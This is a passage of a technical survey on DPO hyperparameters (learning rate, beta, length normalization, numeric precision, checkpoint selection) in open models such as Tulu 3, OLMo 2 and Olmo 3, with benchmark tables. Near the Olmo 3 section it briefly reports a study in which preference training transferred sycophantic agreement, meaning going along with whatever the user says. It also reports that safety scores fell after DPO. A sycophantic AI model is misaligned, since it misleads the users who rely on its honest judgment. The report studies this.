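The model card for the largest version, Ai2's *Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-405B-DPO*, gives scores before and after DPO for all three models. (Ai2 is the Allen Institute's short name.)

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, including benchmarks not shown | 60.4 → 64.4 | 72.6 → 75.9 | 77.5 → 79.6 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled) | 12.4 → 33.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 | 30.4 → 49.8 |
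| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.1 → 82.6 | 82.4 → 85.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 31.5 → 42.0 | 53.7 → 62.3 | 63.4 → 59.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 76.2 → 84.3 | 91.1 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9 → 68.7 | 78.9 → 83.3 | 84.4 → 86.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 67.9 → 65.8 | 82.7 → 81.8 | 88.0 → 88.8 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 86.2 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 |
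| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 | 94.4 → 89.0 | 87.7 → 85.5 |

The two smaller models improved in several areas besides chat. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gain was about 2.5 points for the smallest model and 1.5 for the middle one. The largest model gained only 0.3, so nearly all of its improvement came from that one chat benchmark. Its MATH score dropped by 3.5 points, and the reinforcement learning stage then raised it to 67.3.

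Safety scores fell at every model size, possibly because of the preference data. GPT-4o rated the responses for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, so a refusal could easily lose to an answer that complied. If that is the cause, neither the length-normalized loss nor the single epoch would fix it, because neither changes the preferences.

### SmolTulu and OLMo 2

*SmolTulu* (Alrashed, 2024) applied the recipe to SmolLM2, Hugging Face's 1.7-billion-parameter model. It kept length normalization, β at 5 and the single epoch but made each example's update much larger, on the theory that a small model needs this. One version used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 12 pairs, and the other used 5 × 10⁻⁷ and batches of 32.

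For the first version, the learning rate times the number of updates is about 0.018, six times the figure for Zephyr's three epochs. This overstates how far the weights moved, because small batches give noisy updates that partly cancel. DPO still did that version little harm. Its IFEval score rose from 61.0 to 67.7 and its GSM8K score from 49.0 to 51.6, and its largest drop on any other benchmark was 0.9 points. The gentler version had a larger drop, 3.3 points on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

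Alrashed credits the first version's better math performance to its higher ratio of learning rate to batch size. However, the two versions started from different SFT models, which were 6.2 points apart on GSM8K before DPO and 6.9 points apart after it, so the DPO settings can explain little of the gap. The report also gives a β of 5, which is meant for length-normalized DPO, but prints the ordinary DPO formula beside it. Using that β in the printed formula would restrain a 300-token response 300 times more than Alrashed intended.

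The Allen Institute also used the recipe for its OLMo 2 models, which it pretrained from scratch. The first *OLMo* (2024) had followed Tülu 2's settings, including three epochs of ordinary DPO. For OLMo 2, the institute changed the preference data, drawing responses from 20 models with permissive licenses and from development versions of OLMo 2.

OLMo 2 also needed much higher learning rates than the Llama-based Tülu 3. After trying five values for each size, the developers chose 10⁻⁶ for the 7-billion-parameter model, 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the 13-billion one and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 32-billion one. The largest model got the highest rate, although developers usually lower the rate for larger models. The 7-billion model's rate was the highest they had tried for that size, so an even higher one might have been better.

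| OLMo 2 model | Average | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 36.9 → 40.6 | 2.4 → 9.5 | 52.1 → 59.0 | 36.4 → 39.9 | 93.2 → 89.9 |
| 7B | 51.4 → 55.9 | 10.2 → 27.9 | 74.6 → 82.6 | 61.1 → 60.8 | 94.6 → 93.7 |
| 13B | 56.6 → 62.0 | 11.5 → 38.3 | 76.3 → 82.3 | 68.0 → 67.9 | 94.3 → 90.3 |
| 32B | 61.7 → 68.8 | 16.9 → 44.1 | 78.4 → 85.7 | 76.1 → 78.0 | 93.8 → 91.9 |

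Safety fell again at every size, under a judge that rated the same four qualities. Apart from safety, no score on any of the ten benchmarks fell by more than 0.4 points, even though the training wasn't especially gentle. With about 367,000 prompts and a batch size of 128, the learning rate times the number of updates is 0.0029 for the 7-billion-parameter run, about the same as for Zephyr's three epochs, so one epoch over a large dataset can move a model as far as three over a small one.

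### The same settings on other data

The Tülu 3 settings can still degrade a model when the preference pairs are unsuitable. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trained eight open models on five preference datasets with the length-normalized loss, mostly with β at 5 and one epoch. They kept each model's settings the same across datasets, so their results isolate the effect of the data.

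Training a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters on the Tülu 3 pairs raised its average score from 50.1 to 54.0. A dataset of only coding pairs raised its HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on the science questions of ARC-Challenge from 55.0 to 45.1. The same dataset improved a Qwen model of similar size almost as much in coding, without lowering its ARC-Challenge score. UltraFeedback, which had worked well for Zephyr, lowered SmolLM3's average by 0.9 points and its IFEval score by 5.9.

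Djuhera and colleagues didn't compare the normalized loss with ordinary DPO. They describe DPO as inherently length-normalized, which is true only of the variant they used.

### Direct tests of length normalization

Meng and colleagues compared the two losses in July 2024, a few months before Tülu 3. *FuseChat-3.0* (2025), which trains small models on the outputs of several larger ones, and *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) later made the same comparison. Huang and colleagues tested adding normalization to their own version of DPO, which gives some tokens more weight than others. In the table, "Arena-Hard" is another chat benchmark scored as a win rate.

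| Source | Model | Measure | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B after SFT | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 15.1 | 21.0 |
| Meng and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.8 | 21.7 |
| *FuseChat-3.0* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Average of 14 benchmarks | 46.2 | 47.3 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | Mistral 7B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 94.7 | 93.0 |
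| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* | OLMo 7B after SFT | AlpacaEval | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Arena-Hard | 52.1 | 44.6 |

Normalization helped in two of the seven comparisons. Meng and colleagues attribute their mixed results to response length. In the data for the first Mistral model, the chosen responses were often much longer than the rejected ones, but the lengths were similar in the data for the second. The result from Huang and colleagues fits this explanation, because their chosen responses averaged 357 tokens and their rejected ones 366, leaving hardly any length bias to correct. Normalization did raise their length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score by 1.2 points, but it lowered the raw win rate by 2.6.

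Huang and colleagues suggest another reason for the losses. Ordinary DPO corresponds to maximizing a response's total reward, while the length-normalized version corresponds to maximizing the average reward per token, which isn't quite what the developer wants.

The three AlpacaEval results are weaker evidence against normalization than they look, because they are raw win rates, which favour long answers. A loss that discourages length could lower them without making the answers worse. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* also proposes adding a regularization term to the normalized loss. With that term, the normalized loss came within 0.4 points of ordinary DPO on the first two models and beat it by 1.6 points on the third.

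*FuseChat-3.0* reports the result most favourable to the Tülu 3 recipe, since its comparison covers many skills and both runs lasted one epoch. Length normalization raised the score by 1.1 points, mostly through mathematics and coding. The project still used ordinary DPO for its Qwen and Gemma models. The scale of β also differed, at 10 for the normalized loss and 0.01 for the ordinary one.

Tuning may matter as much as the choice of loss. *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) compared the methods across many combinations of settings. Among the best 1 percent of settings, length-normalized DPO gave shorter answers than ordinary DPO and drifted less from the SFT model. Among the best 10 percent, ordinary DPO drifted less, but only because many of its runs had barely learned anything. Among the best 25 percent, length-normalized DPO produced more of the longest answers.

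SimPO benefits from normalization more reliably. Without it, its length-controlled score fell from 21.5 to 11.9 on the first Mistral model and from 32.1 to 19.1 on the second. This is probably because SimPO has no reference model. A longer response nearly always has a lower log-probability, and DPO removes much of that effect by subtracting the reference model's log-probability for the same response.

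Averaging over tokens doesn't by itself protect a model's other skills. When Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on pairs of its own responses, its GSM8K score fell from 68.7 to 49.8 with ordinary DPO and to 50.7 with SimPO, which averages over tokens. Both methods raised its chat scores.

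## Learning rate and amount of data as the brake: Olmo 3 and other reports

In December 2025, the Allen Institute for AI reported that DPO improved its Olmo 3 models only up to a point, after which further training lowered their scores. That point differed from task to task. Ettinger and colleagues kept β at 5, as in Tülu 3, and tuned the learning rate and the number of preference pairs to stop each run near the best point.

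### Where more pairs stopped helping

The evidence is a plot of scores on three benchmarks against the number of pairs. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose until about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more pairs made no difference or lowered the scores. Scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, hadn't yet levelled off when the other two began to drop, so no single number of pairs was best for all three.

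Each run lasted one epoch, so runs with more pairs also made more updates, and the plot doesn't show their separate effects. In the Tülu 3 experiments, using six times as many pairs hardly changed the average score. This is compatible with the plot, because an average can stay flat while some skills improve and others decline.

Olmo 3's final runs used 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, so the range of 75,000 to 100,000 isn't a general rule even within Olmo 3. The plot covers only one of the kinds of pairs in the final data, although early experiments with a second kind gave similar curves. The best number of pairs should also depend on the learning rate, since a lower rate needs more updates to change the model by the same amount.

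With one epoch and batches of 128, the number of pairs determines the number of updates, so 100,000 pairs give 781. It also determines how quickly the learning rate changes. In Olmo 3's DPO runs, the learning rate rises to its peak over the first tenth of the updates and then falls linearly. A checkpoint from the middle of a long run is therefore no substitute for a shorter run. Halfway through a run over 200,000 pairs, the learning rate is still 56 percent of its peak, and the rates of all the updates so far add up to 44 percent more than in a complete run over 100,000 pairs.

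The family has two kinds of model. Olmo 3 Think writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Olmo 3 Instruct answers directly. The report lists DPO settings for three models:

- Think 7B had 150,000 pairs and a peak learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸.
- Think 32B had 200,000 pairs and a rate of 7 × 10⁻⁸.
- Instruct 7B had 260,000 pairs and a rate of 10⁻⁶.

The list has no column for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model, which the institute trained later. The next table, which shows scores before and after DPO, includes that model.

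| Benchmark | Think 7B | Instruct 7B | Instruct 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, length-controlled) | 43.9 → 50.6 | 21.8 → 43.3 | 42.2 → 69.7 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 → 74.6 | 6.7 → 23.5 | 12.7 → 35.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 94.4 → 92.4 | 65.1 → 79.6 | 74.4 → 86.6 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 → 60.6 | 18.0 → 28.4 | 30.6 → 51.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 67.8 → 75.1 | 20.0 → 18.8 | 35.4 → 49.6 |
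| IFEval (instructions a program can check) | 77.9 → 75.9 | 81.7 → 82.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 74.9 → 74.8 | 67.1 → 69.1 | 79.0 → 81.9 |
| Safety | 65.8 → 67.7 | 89.5 → 89.9 | 92.1 → 88.9 |

None of these three models lost more than 3.2 points on any benchmark, including those not shown here. The clearest decline was in following precise instructions, where both Think models lost between 1.4 and 2.6 points on two tests. Reinforcement learning later more than made up for this. The chosen settings therefore did little harm, but only the plot shows what happened when DPO went on too long.

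It is unclear why the Think models needed a learning rate more than ten times lower than Instruct 7B's. One possible reason is the length of their answers, since small changes in each token's probability add up over thousands of tokens of reasoning. Another is that the Think models already scored well after SFT, so they had more performance to lose.

### Pairs with a deliberate gap in quality

For the Think models' pairs, Qwen3 32B generated every chosen response and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B generated every rejected one, and no judge compared them. This approach follows *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which holds that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either one. Further SFT on the stronger model's responses made Olmo 3 Think worse, but DPO on pairs containing such responses improved it.

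The Instruct data combined pairs of this kind, written without reasoning, with pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged. To make the judged pairs, the team updated the pipeline behind Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 with a better judge and better models to write the responses. At first, these pairs gave an average score of 55.4, compared with 55.5 for the old OLMo 2 pairs. Ettinger and colleagues suspect that nearly all the new responses were good, which left little contrast within each pair. Making sure that weak models wrote some of the responses raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst response raised it to 57.4. Zephyr's developers, by contrast, had picked the rejected response at random to make the pairs harder to tell apart.

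A consistent gap may also help explain why more pairs stopped helping. If the same two models write every pair, the model in training can learn to tell them apart by superficial habits, such as how long their responses are, and later pairs mostly reinforce those habits. In a fifth of the pairs from the two Qwen models, the chosen response was longer by about 564 tokens or more. Olmo 3 used the length-normalized loss, but that alone evidently didn't keep answers short enough for its developers, who still had to filter the chat and multi-turn pairs so that the two responses differed by at most 100 tokens.

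The filter lowered mathematics scores after DPO because longer answers help in mathematics. Ettinger and colleagues accepted this because they preferred the shorter answers when they tried the models. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained with the filter also performed better after reinforcement learning, and runs that started from the model trained without it tended to become unstable earlier.

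Limiting the amount of training doesn't stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait on which the two writers differ. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reused the settings of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model with many different pairs of writers. The trained model's rate of sycophantic agreement, or going along with what the user says, correlated with the ratio between the two writers' rates.

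### What sets how far a run can move the model

DPO runs usually rely on Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient by its recent size. If g is the gradient for one weight and η is the learning rate, an update changes that weight by roughly

Δθ ≈ −η · mean(g) / √mean(g²)

where both means are running averages over recent updates. If the gradients keep pointing the same way, the fraction is close to 1 in size and the weight moves by η. If they keep changing sign, it is close to 0. Over a whole run, then, a weight can move by about the sum of all the learning rates at most.

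When the learning rate rises linearly from zero to its peak and then falls linearly back to zero, the rates across all updates sum to half the peak rate times the number of updates. Olmo 3's Instruct 7B made about 2,030 updates with a peak rate of 10⁻⁶, so no weight could move by much more than 0.001. Keeping the rate at its peak throughout would have doubled this limit.

For a fixed number of pairs, batch size determines the number of updates. Batches of 32 instead of 128 would have quadrupled the limit on movement to about 0.004. The actual movement would have grown by less, because updates from small batches partly cancel out.

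The limit doesn't depend on β. β multiplies the whole DPO gradient, but multiplying every g by the same number leaves Adam's fraction unchanged. A larger β also makes σ(−m) shrink sooner for correctly ranked pairs, so later updates come mostly from pairs the model still gets wrong, which can greatly change the direction of training. But even when all the gradients shrink together, Adam scales them back up, so smaller gradients don't reliably stop the model from changing.

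*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes the learning rate as controlling the size of the update and β as controlling the strength of the preference signal. Models trained with the worst hyperparameter combinations performed worse than the SFT starting point.

Yan and colleagues call β the most sensitive setting in DPO and the learning rate less significant. But their appendix gives the learning rate as 5 × 10⁻⁷ in one sentence and 5 × 10⁻⁶ in another, so it's hard to know what they compared. *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) found that changing either β or the learning rate made only modest differences in a test on recognizing paraphrases, where the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected one the wrong label. It suggests that a β above 0.2,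 the best value in its test, made updates too aggressive, which is the reverse of the usual theory. With a plain optimizer, the β that multiplies the gradient would have that effect early in training, but Adam removes most of it.

The usable learning rate also depends on the loss. *GAW-PO* (2026) followed the recipe for Olmo 3's Instruct 7B but used ordinary DPO with β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶. In the same set-up, the model didn't learn with SimPO at 10⁻⁶ and needed 2 × 10⁻⁶. For KTO, which trains on single responses marked as good or bad, the paper kept the rate at 10⁻⁶ because higher rates degrade training.

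### The disclosed settings side by side

The table lists the DPO settings that the main model reports disclose. The last column gives the peak learning rate times the number of updates. A dash marks a setting that the report doesn't disclose, or a product that can't be computed because a setting is missing.

| Model | Loss | Peak learning rate | β | Batch size | Epochs | Pairs | Rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
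| Zephyr-7B (2023) | Ordinary DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 32 | 3 | 64,000 | 0.003 |
| Tülu 2 (2023) | Ordinary DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.1 | 32 | 3 | 64,000 | 0.003 |
| Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | DPO with NLL term | 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 3 × 10⁻⁷ (range searched) | 0.0003 to 0.003 (range searched) | 256 | 1 | 160,000 | at most 0.0002 |
| Llama 3 (2024) | DPO with NLL term and masked formatting tokens | 10⁻⁵ | 0.1 | – | – | – | – |
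| Tülu 3 8B (2024) | Length-normalized DPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 128 | 1 | 271,409 | 0.001 |
| Tülu 3 70B (2024) | Length-normalized DPO | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 128 | 1 | 334,302 | 0.0005 |
| Qwen2.5 (2024) | DPO with online merging | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | – | – | 1 | 150,000 | – |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B (2025) | Length-normalized DPO | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 | 128 | 1 | 150,000 | 0.00009 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B (2025) | Length-normalized DPO | 7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 | 128 | 1 | 200,000 | 0.0001 |
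| Olmo 3 Instruct 7B (2025) | Length-normalized DPO | 10⁻⁶ | 5 | 128 | 1 | 260,000 | 0.002 |

How far training can move a model's weights depends on the number of updates as well as the learning rate. Olmo 3's Instruct 7B had twice Zephyr's learning rate but could move its weights only two-thirds as far, because it was trained with a third as many updates. Think 7B had about a sixth of Zephyr's rate but could move its weights only about a thirtieth as far. In the part of Apertus 70B's training that used a fixed dataset, run in 2026, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was 0.0019, close to the figure for Instruct 7B.

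All the products that can be computed are 0.003 or lower, but they span a factor of about 30, so they don't show which value is best. Developers also rarely publish their failed runs. The values in the β column are even harder to compare because length normalization puts β on a different scale.

The right learning rate depends partly on which weights are trained. Many researchers train only small added matrices, called LoRA adapters, which usually need much higher rates than training all the weights does. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025), the best of five rates for a Llama 3 8B model with adapters was 3 × 10⁻⁴. When the researchers trained all the weights of the same SFT model with a method that selects pairs by difficulty, the best of five was 10⁻⁶. The two runs also differed in batch size and method, so the 300-fold gap can't be attributed to adapters alone, but it is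 too large to ignore when copying a rate.

### Numerical precision can change the best rate

The table also omits the precision of the stored weights. Many training programs keep a copy of the weights in FP32, a 32-bit format, and add each update to that copy. To save memory, some add updates directly to weights in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. BF16 values near 0.02 are about 0.0001 apart, so an update of 10⁻⁶ to a weight of that size is lost to rounding. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, updates change only weights smaller than about 0.0005. At Olmo 3 Think's rate of 8 × 10⁻⁸, they would change only weights below about 0.00004, and the run would hardly train the model.

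Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, measured the effect on DPO. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 61,141 UltraFeedback pairs, with β at 0.1, batches of 8 and a constant learning rate. When they trained all 16 transformer blocks (the stacked layers that make up most of the model), the best rate was about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ with an FP32 copy and 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ with direct BF16 updates. That is a 32-fold difference with the same model, pairs and loss.

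They mainly wanted a way to search for a learning rate using less compute. They trained only the last few blocks of a model, found the best rate, and worked out how it changes as more blocks are trained. The best rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of trained blocks, k, with FP32, and roughly in proportion to the square root of k with direct BF16 updates.

Their explanation is based on the observation that every block contributes about equally to lowering the loss. If 16 blocks train instead of one, each update lowers the loss about 16 times as much. Without rounding, the learning rate would have to be 16 times lower to keep the effect of an update the same. But in BF16, cutting the rate also causes more of the weight changes to be rounded away, so a rate four times lower weakens the update about 16-fold. When k blocks train, dividing the rate by the square root of k is therefore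 enough.

For the Llama model with FP32, the best rate was 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ when only the last block was trained, and dividing by 16 gives the rate for the whole model. Chen and colleagues saw the same two patterns in a second DPO test, which trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 SFT model on 24,000 of its own preference pairs with the length-normalized loss and a β of 5. They also found that overshooting the best rate raised the loss more sharply when more blocks were being trained, so reusing a rate tuned on one block for the whole model is risky.

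For DPO, though, the "best" learning rate is the one with the lowest loss on training or held-out pairs. Chen and colleagues didn't test the DPO models on chat or other skills. Zephyr's held-out loss ended above the level of random guessing while its chat scores rose, so the rate with the lowest loss may not give the best model. The curves with an FP32 copy were also flatter around the minimum, particularly for the larger models with few blocks in training, so the exact best rate is uncertain.

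### Llama 3's unusually high learning rate

Meta's learning rate for DPO on Llama 3 was 10⁻⁵, 20 times Zephyr's and 10 times the next highest in the table. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), which compares DPO with related losses on models of up to 8 billion parameters, tried nothing above 10⁻⁶ for preference training. Meta's choice looks even stranger because developers commonly lower the rate as models grow, and the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters.

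Meta's learning rate of 10⁻⁵ would be unremarkable if the run was short. At that rate, 300 updates give the same product of learning rate and number of updates as Zephyr's 6,000 at its lower rate. Meta's DPO took fewer updates than its SFT, but Meta didn't disclose the number or the batch size. With batches of 512, for example, 300 updates would cover about 154,000 pairs.

At similar learning rates, Shi and colleagues' models got worse after about 1,000 updates. If Llama 3 behaved the same way, Meta would have had to stop training well before the end of a typical epoch with small batches.

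Meta's weight averaging, NLL term and pairs from recent models may also have made a high learning rate tolerable. Precision is another possible explanation for the gap between Meta's rate and Zephyr's, since the 32-fold difference that Chen and colleagues measured is larger than that gap.

Nobody has published a test of any of these explanations. A test would require rerunning Meta's recipe at a lower learning rate or without one of its safeguards. Copying Meta's rate without the missing settings is risky. At 10⁻⁵, one epoch over Olmo 3's 260,000 Instruct pairs in batches of 128 would give a product of learning rate and number of steps of 0.02, nearly seven times Zephyr's.

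### A collapse in a 70-billion-parameter model

An even higher learning rate led a model to break down in work by Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), researchers at Meta and elsewhere. Their paper, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, introduced Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from people in five countries. In a preliminary experiment, they tested whether DPO and other methods could steer models towards particular values, such as traditional or secular ones. They trained Llama-3.3-70B to favour "self-expression" values, which emphasize individual autonomy, with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a β of 0.05. The model began to produce counting sequences and repeat itself. They raised β to 0.2 for that model only.

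A larger β can plausibly help in such a case. If the chosen response's log-ratio is already 60 above the rejected one's, σ(−m) is 0.047 with β at 0.05 but only about 0.000006 with β at 0.2, so the pair has almost no further influence. The model then stops widening gaps that are already large, and widening those gaps is the training most likely to push probability onto text outside the pairs.

The learning rate was 40 times Zephyr's, and a lower one might have prevented the collapse with β left at 0.05. The episode therefore doesn't show that β was the cause, or that raising it was the best remedy. *Online Merging Optimizers* gives some evidence that a small β was to blame, since DPO on a Qwen model did much worse with β at 0.001 than at 0.1. But 0.001 is 50 times smaller than the β that failed here.

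*Alignment For Performance Improvement in Conversation Bots* (2024) reports that preference training also made a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, repetitive unless the learning rate was much lower than in SFT. The developers used two losses, KTO and IPO, the latter a variant of DPO that gives the preference gap a fixed target. They settled on rates of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for KTO and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for IPO, against 5 × 10⁻⁴ for SFT, but published no scores for the runs that failed.

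## Choosing the settings and the checkpoint: evidence from 2026

Developers find DPO's learning rate, β and stopping point by trial, because the theory doesn't supply them. They train with several settings, save checkpoints, score the results and keep one model. In October 2026, Mahadik and colleagues tested ways of scoring on eight models and found that the score that is easiest to compute, the DPO loss on held-out pairs, poorly predicts which settings give the best model.

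### Saving checkpoints and keeping the best

To select a checkpoint, a developer saves the weights at regular intervals and scores each saved model on a set of development tasks, which should appear in neither the training data nor the final test. The developer keeps the checkpoint with the best score and runs the final test only on that one. This protects against training too long, even if nobody knows in advance when to stop. It doesn't help if every checkpoint is bad, and each extra checkpoint requires another round of evaluation.

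*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) follows this procedure for models that use software tools. Its DPO runs include an NLL term and last 200 or 300 updates. It saves a checkpoint every 50 updates, which gives only four to six candidates per run, and picks among them by accuracy on development tasks.

*StageWell* (2026), which trains models for supportive conversations in Chinese, saves a DPO checkpoint every 20 updates and keeps at most ten. Its developers watch the training loss and an evaluation metric. If the loss keeps falling while the metric stalls, they take the checkpoint with the best metric. They held out no preference pairs, and training loss tends to fall whether or not the answers improve, so the choice of checkpoint depends mostly on the metric. If the software deletes the oldest checkpoints first, the limit of ten leaves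 only those from the last 200 updates, and any better checkpoint from earlier in training is lost.

When the learning rate falls during the run, a checkpoint from the middle is also no substitute for a complete shorter run. If the best checkpoint is halfway through, it may be worth training again with a schedule that ends there.

Reports on well-known open models vary in how much they disclose about their choices. The Tülu 3 report gives a score for every setting in its ablation, while NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 report gives only the ranges searched. According to Mahadik and colleagues, open recipes often used a fixed set of capability benchmarks to guide such choices, and other developers then reused the settings for related models.

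### Choosing on a benchmark inflates the score

The highest of several scores is usually high partly by luck. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each answers 500 development questions with a true accuracy of 50 percent. Each measured score then has a standard error of about 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the ten scores would be about 3.4 points too high on average. In practice the errors are correlated, because the checkpoints come from the same run and answer the same questions, so the inflation is smaller. The chosen checkpoint may still be a good one, but its score needs checking on fresh questions.

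*PragReST* (2026) shows one way to choose a checkpoint, for a model trained with reinforcement learning to understand implied meanings. Its developers generated a new selection set, removed anything that also appeared in the training data, and scored every checkpoint on the same examples. They then tested the best-scoring checkpoint on separate benchmarks. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finalizes each choice of checkpoint before scoring it on an independent pool of questions. It also scores the last checkpoint of the run to measure how much the selection gained.

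*Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) is less careful. It scored 16 DPO settings on the full tau2-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. The search was worthwhile, since one setting cut the score on banking tasks to 0.01 and another badly damaged skills on airline and retail tasks. The paper reports that DPO raised the share of retail tasks with every action correct from 41 to 46 percent, but this gain is probably somewhat too high because the paper also used tau2-bench to help choose the winning setting.

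A benchmark used for selection also has to cover the skills the developer wants to keep. NVIDIA found that plain DPO raised MT-Bench scores but lowered MMLU scores, so a developer who looked only at MT-Bench would have picked a model that had lost knowledge.

### The same grid on eight models

Mahadik and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned all eight on the same SFT data, then ran one epoch of ordinary DPO on 258,622 of the preference pairs used for Olmo 3's Instruct models. Each DPO run took about 2,031 updates with batches of 128.

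Every model was tested with the same nine combinations of learning rate (1, 2 or 4 × 10⁻⁶) and β (0.01, 0.02 or 0.04). The Qwen models were also tested with extra combinations, for a total of 18 at the 4-billion-parameter size.

Four of the eleven benchmarks used a judge model to score chat: Arena-Hard, MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and an Elo rating based on comparisons with other models' answers. The other seven covered science, mathematics, common sense, truthfulness and following precise instructions, and used fixed answers or rules for scoring. Because the benchmarks had different scales, Mahadik and colleagues converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average across settings, then took the mean across benchmarks.

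At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart. A model that leads by d points should win a comparison with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), so the best setting would beat the worst in 84.5 percent of comparisons. DPO gained 176 points over the SFT model, which implies a win rate of 73.3 percent. If that is the gain at the best setting, the worst setting ended about 119 points below the SFT model and would beat it about a third of the time. The learning rates at this size were moderate, ranging from 4 × 10⁻⁷ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, all below the rate Meta used for Llama 3.

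The study ran each setting with only one random seed, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance. It also covers only ordinary DPO. Olmo 3's developers used nearly the same pairs but with the length-normalized loss and a β of 5, which is on a different scale from the study's β values. Even so, the best overall learning rate for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model was 10⁻⁶, the same as for Olmo 3's Instruct 7B.

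### Why held-out loss picks poor settings

After each run, Mahadik and colleagues measured the DPO loss on 1,300 held-out pairs. They then asked how good a model a developer would get by choosing the setting with the lowest loss. Their measure was normalized regret:

regret = (best score − score of the chosen setting) / (best score − worst score)

Regret is 0 for the best setting and 1 for the worst. If the scores were evenly spread between best and worst, picking at random would give an average regret of 0.5. The table also shows the rank correlation between low loss and high scores, which would be 1 if the two orders matched and 0 if they were unrelated. The "earlier search" was a preliminary experiment in which an algorithm ran 20 trials for each Qwen model to look for the lowest held-out loss.

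| Choosing by held-out loss | Fixed-answer benchmarks | Chat benchmarks | All eleven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grids: regret | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Main grids: rank correlation | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Earlier search: regret | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Earlier search: rank correlation | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.54 |

In the main grids, choosing the setting with the lowest loss worked about as well as choosing at random. For the smallest model, it led to the worst setting for chat.

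Held-out loss did better in the earlier search. At 4 and 14 billion parameters, the settings with the lowest loss were also the best on the fixed-answer benchmarks. Part of the difference may come from measuring regret relative to the worst setting. The search covered β values up to 1 and higher learning rates, so it probably included some very bad settings, which would make other mistakes look smaller. It also started from SFT models trained with a slightly different loss. But the correlations, which don't depend on how bad the worst setting is, also differ sharply for fixed-answer benchmarks. The case against held-out loss is therefore strong for chat but less settled for other skills.

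One reason the loss can mislead is that β is part of it. Suppose the chosen response's log-ratio is 20 above the rejected one's on a held-out pair. With β at 0.01, the margin is 0.2 and the loss is 0.60. With β at 0.04, the margin is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37, even though a model with the same probabilities would write the same answers. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also compared learning rates separately at each β. The correlation with the overall score still ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest, so β isn't the whole problem. (These figures are rough, because most β values had only a few learning rates to compare.)

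The loss also penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Zephyr ended with a higher held-out loss than the SFT model even though its answers had improved, so selecting strictly by lowest loss would have meant choosing the SFT model.

A deeper problem is that the loss is computed on responses that other models wrote. Many of the pairs used here set a strong Qwen model's response against a weak one's, so a low loss may mainly show that the trained model can tell which model wrote which response. It doesn't show what the trained model itself writes, or which other responses gained any probability that these lost.

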